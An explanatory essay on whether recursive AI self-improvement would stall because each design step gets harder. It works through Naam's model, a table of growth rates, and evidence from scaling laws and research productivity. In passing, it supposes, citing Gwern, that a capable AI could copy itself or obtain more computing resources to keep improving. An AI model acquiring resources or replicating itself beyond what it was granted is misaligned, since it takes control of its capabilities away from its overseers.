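If each AI could design a more capable one, any early limits might not last long. Naam argues that this process would stall because each improvement is harder than the last. He first claimed that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

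Naam's later, more careful version defines a mind's level as its ability to do AI research, and assumes that a mind of level 1 can design one of level 2 in one generation. If the work needed to design a mind grows as the square of that mind's level, designing the level 2 mind takes 2² = 4 units. The level 2 mind works twice as fast, so it can do 8 units in the same time, enough to design a mind of level √8, or about 2.83. The table gives the results for this and other growth rates.

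| Work needed to design a mind of level x | Levels of successive minds | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional to x | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | None |
| Proportional to x² | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| Proportional to x³ | 1, 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Proportional to eˣ | 1, 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10 | 3.15 |

The limits depend on two assumptions. The first is that computing resources stay fixed, but Gwern argues that a capable AI could obtain more. The second is that every mind designs its successor from scratch, but researchers normally build on earlier work.

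Suppose instead that earlier work carries over. In the x² case, going from level 2 to level 3 takes only 9 − 4 = 5 units. A level-2 mind does 8 units per generation, so it needs about 0.6 of a generation. Each later level takes slightly less time, approaching half a generation, so the AI passes the supposed limit of 4 and keeps improving at a steady rate. The eˣ case has no limit either, but progress becomes extremely slow. Going from level 9 to level 10 takes about 200 generations.

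So rising difficulty doesn't by itself create a ceiling, and the important question is how steeply it rises. Progress could still be slow. lazygraduatestudent suggested that if people take 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, that AI might need another 100 years to make its own design twice as good, even with far more computing power.

Complexity theory gives no estimate of the steepness. Finding the best weights for a neural network is NP-hard, but engineers train useful networks without finding them. The proof that multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^2.25 arithmetic operations limits one of the main operations in today's AI. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this limit still allows up to a thousand times fewer operations than the schoolbook method, ignoring constant factors. Designers can also approximate the products or use networks that need fewer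 of them.

The available evidence comes from the history of technology and is conflicting. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error was inversely proportional to roughly the 0.05 power of the computing used to train it. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times more computing. But a modest reduction in average error can mean that a model has learned a new skill.

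Better methods have offset part of the need for computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Ideas had become harder to find, but the number of components on a chip had risen about a millionfold over the same period. If the chips had been doing the research, and their research ability had risen even a fraction as fast as their component count, progress would have sped up.

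More research effort doesn't always produce proportionally more progress, however. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years. They cite a study of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. They expect AI to take over AI research gradually, and think that even if the research sped up, safety testing and the need to learn from real use would slow AI's effects on the world.

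We can't tell from these estimates how steeply the resources needed for further progress rise, because each estimate measures something different. Halving a model's prediction error, fitting twice as many components on a chip and doubling an AI's ability to do research may require very different amounts of resources. Pebblebed's objection that "intelligence" has no technical definition applies to both sides of this dispute. Without an agreed unit, nobody can prove that each further step must require more resources than an AI could obtain, or that it won't.
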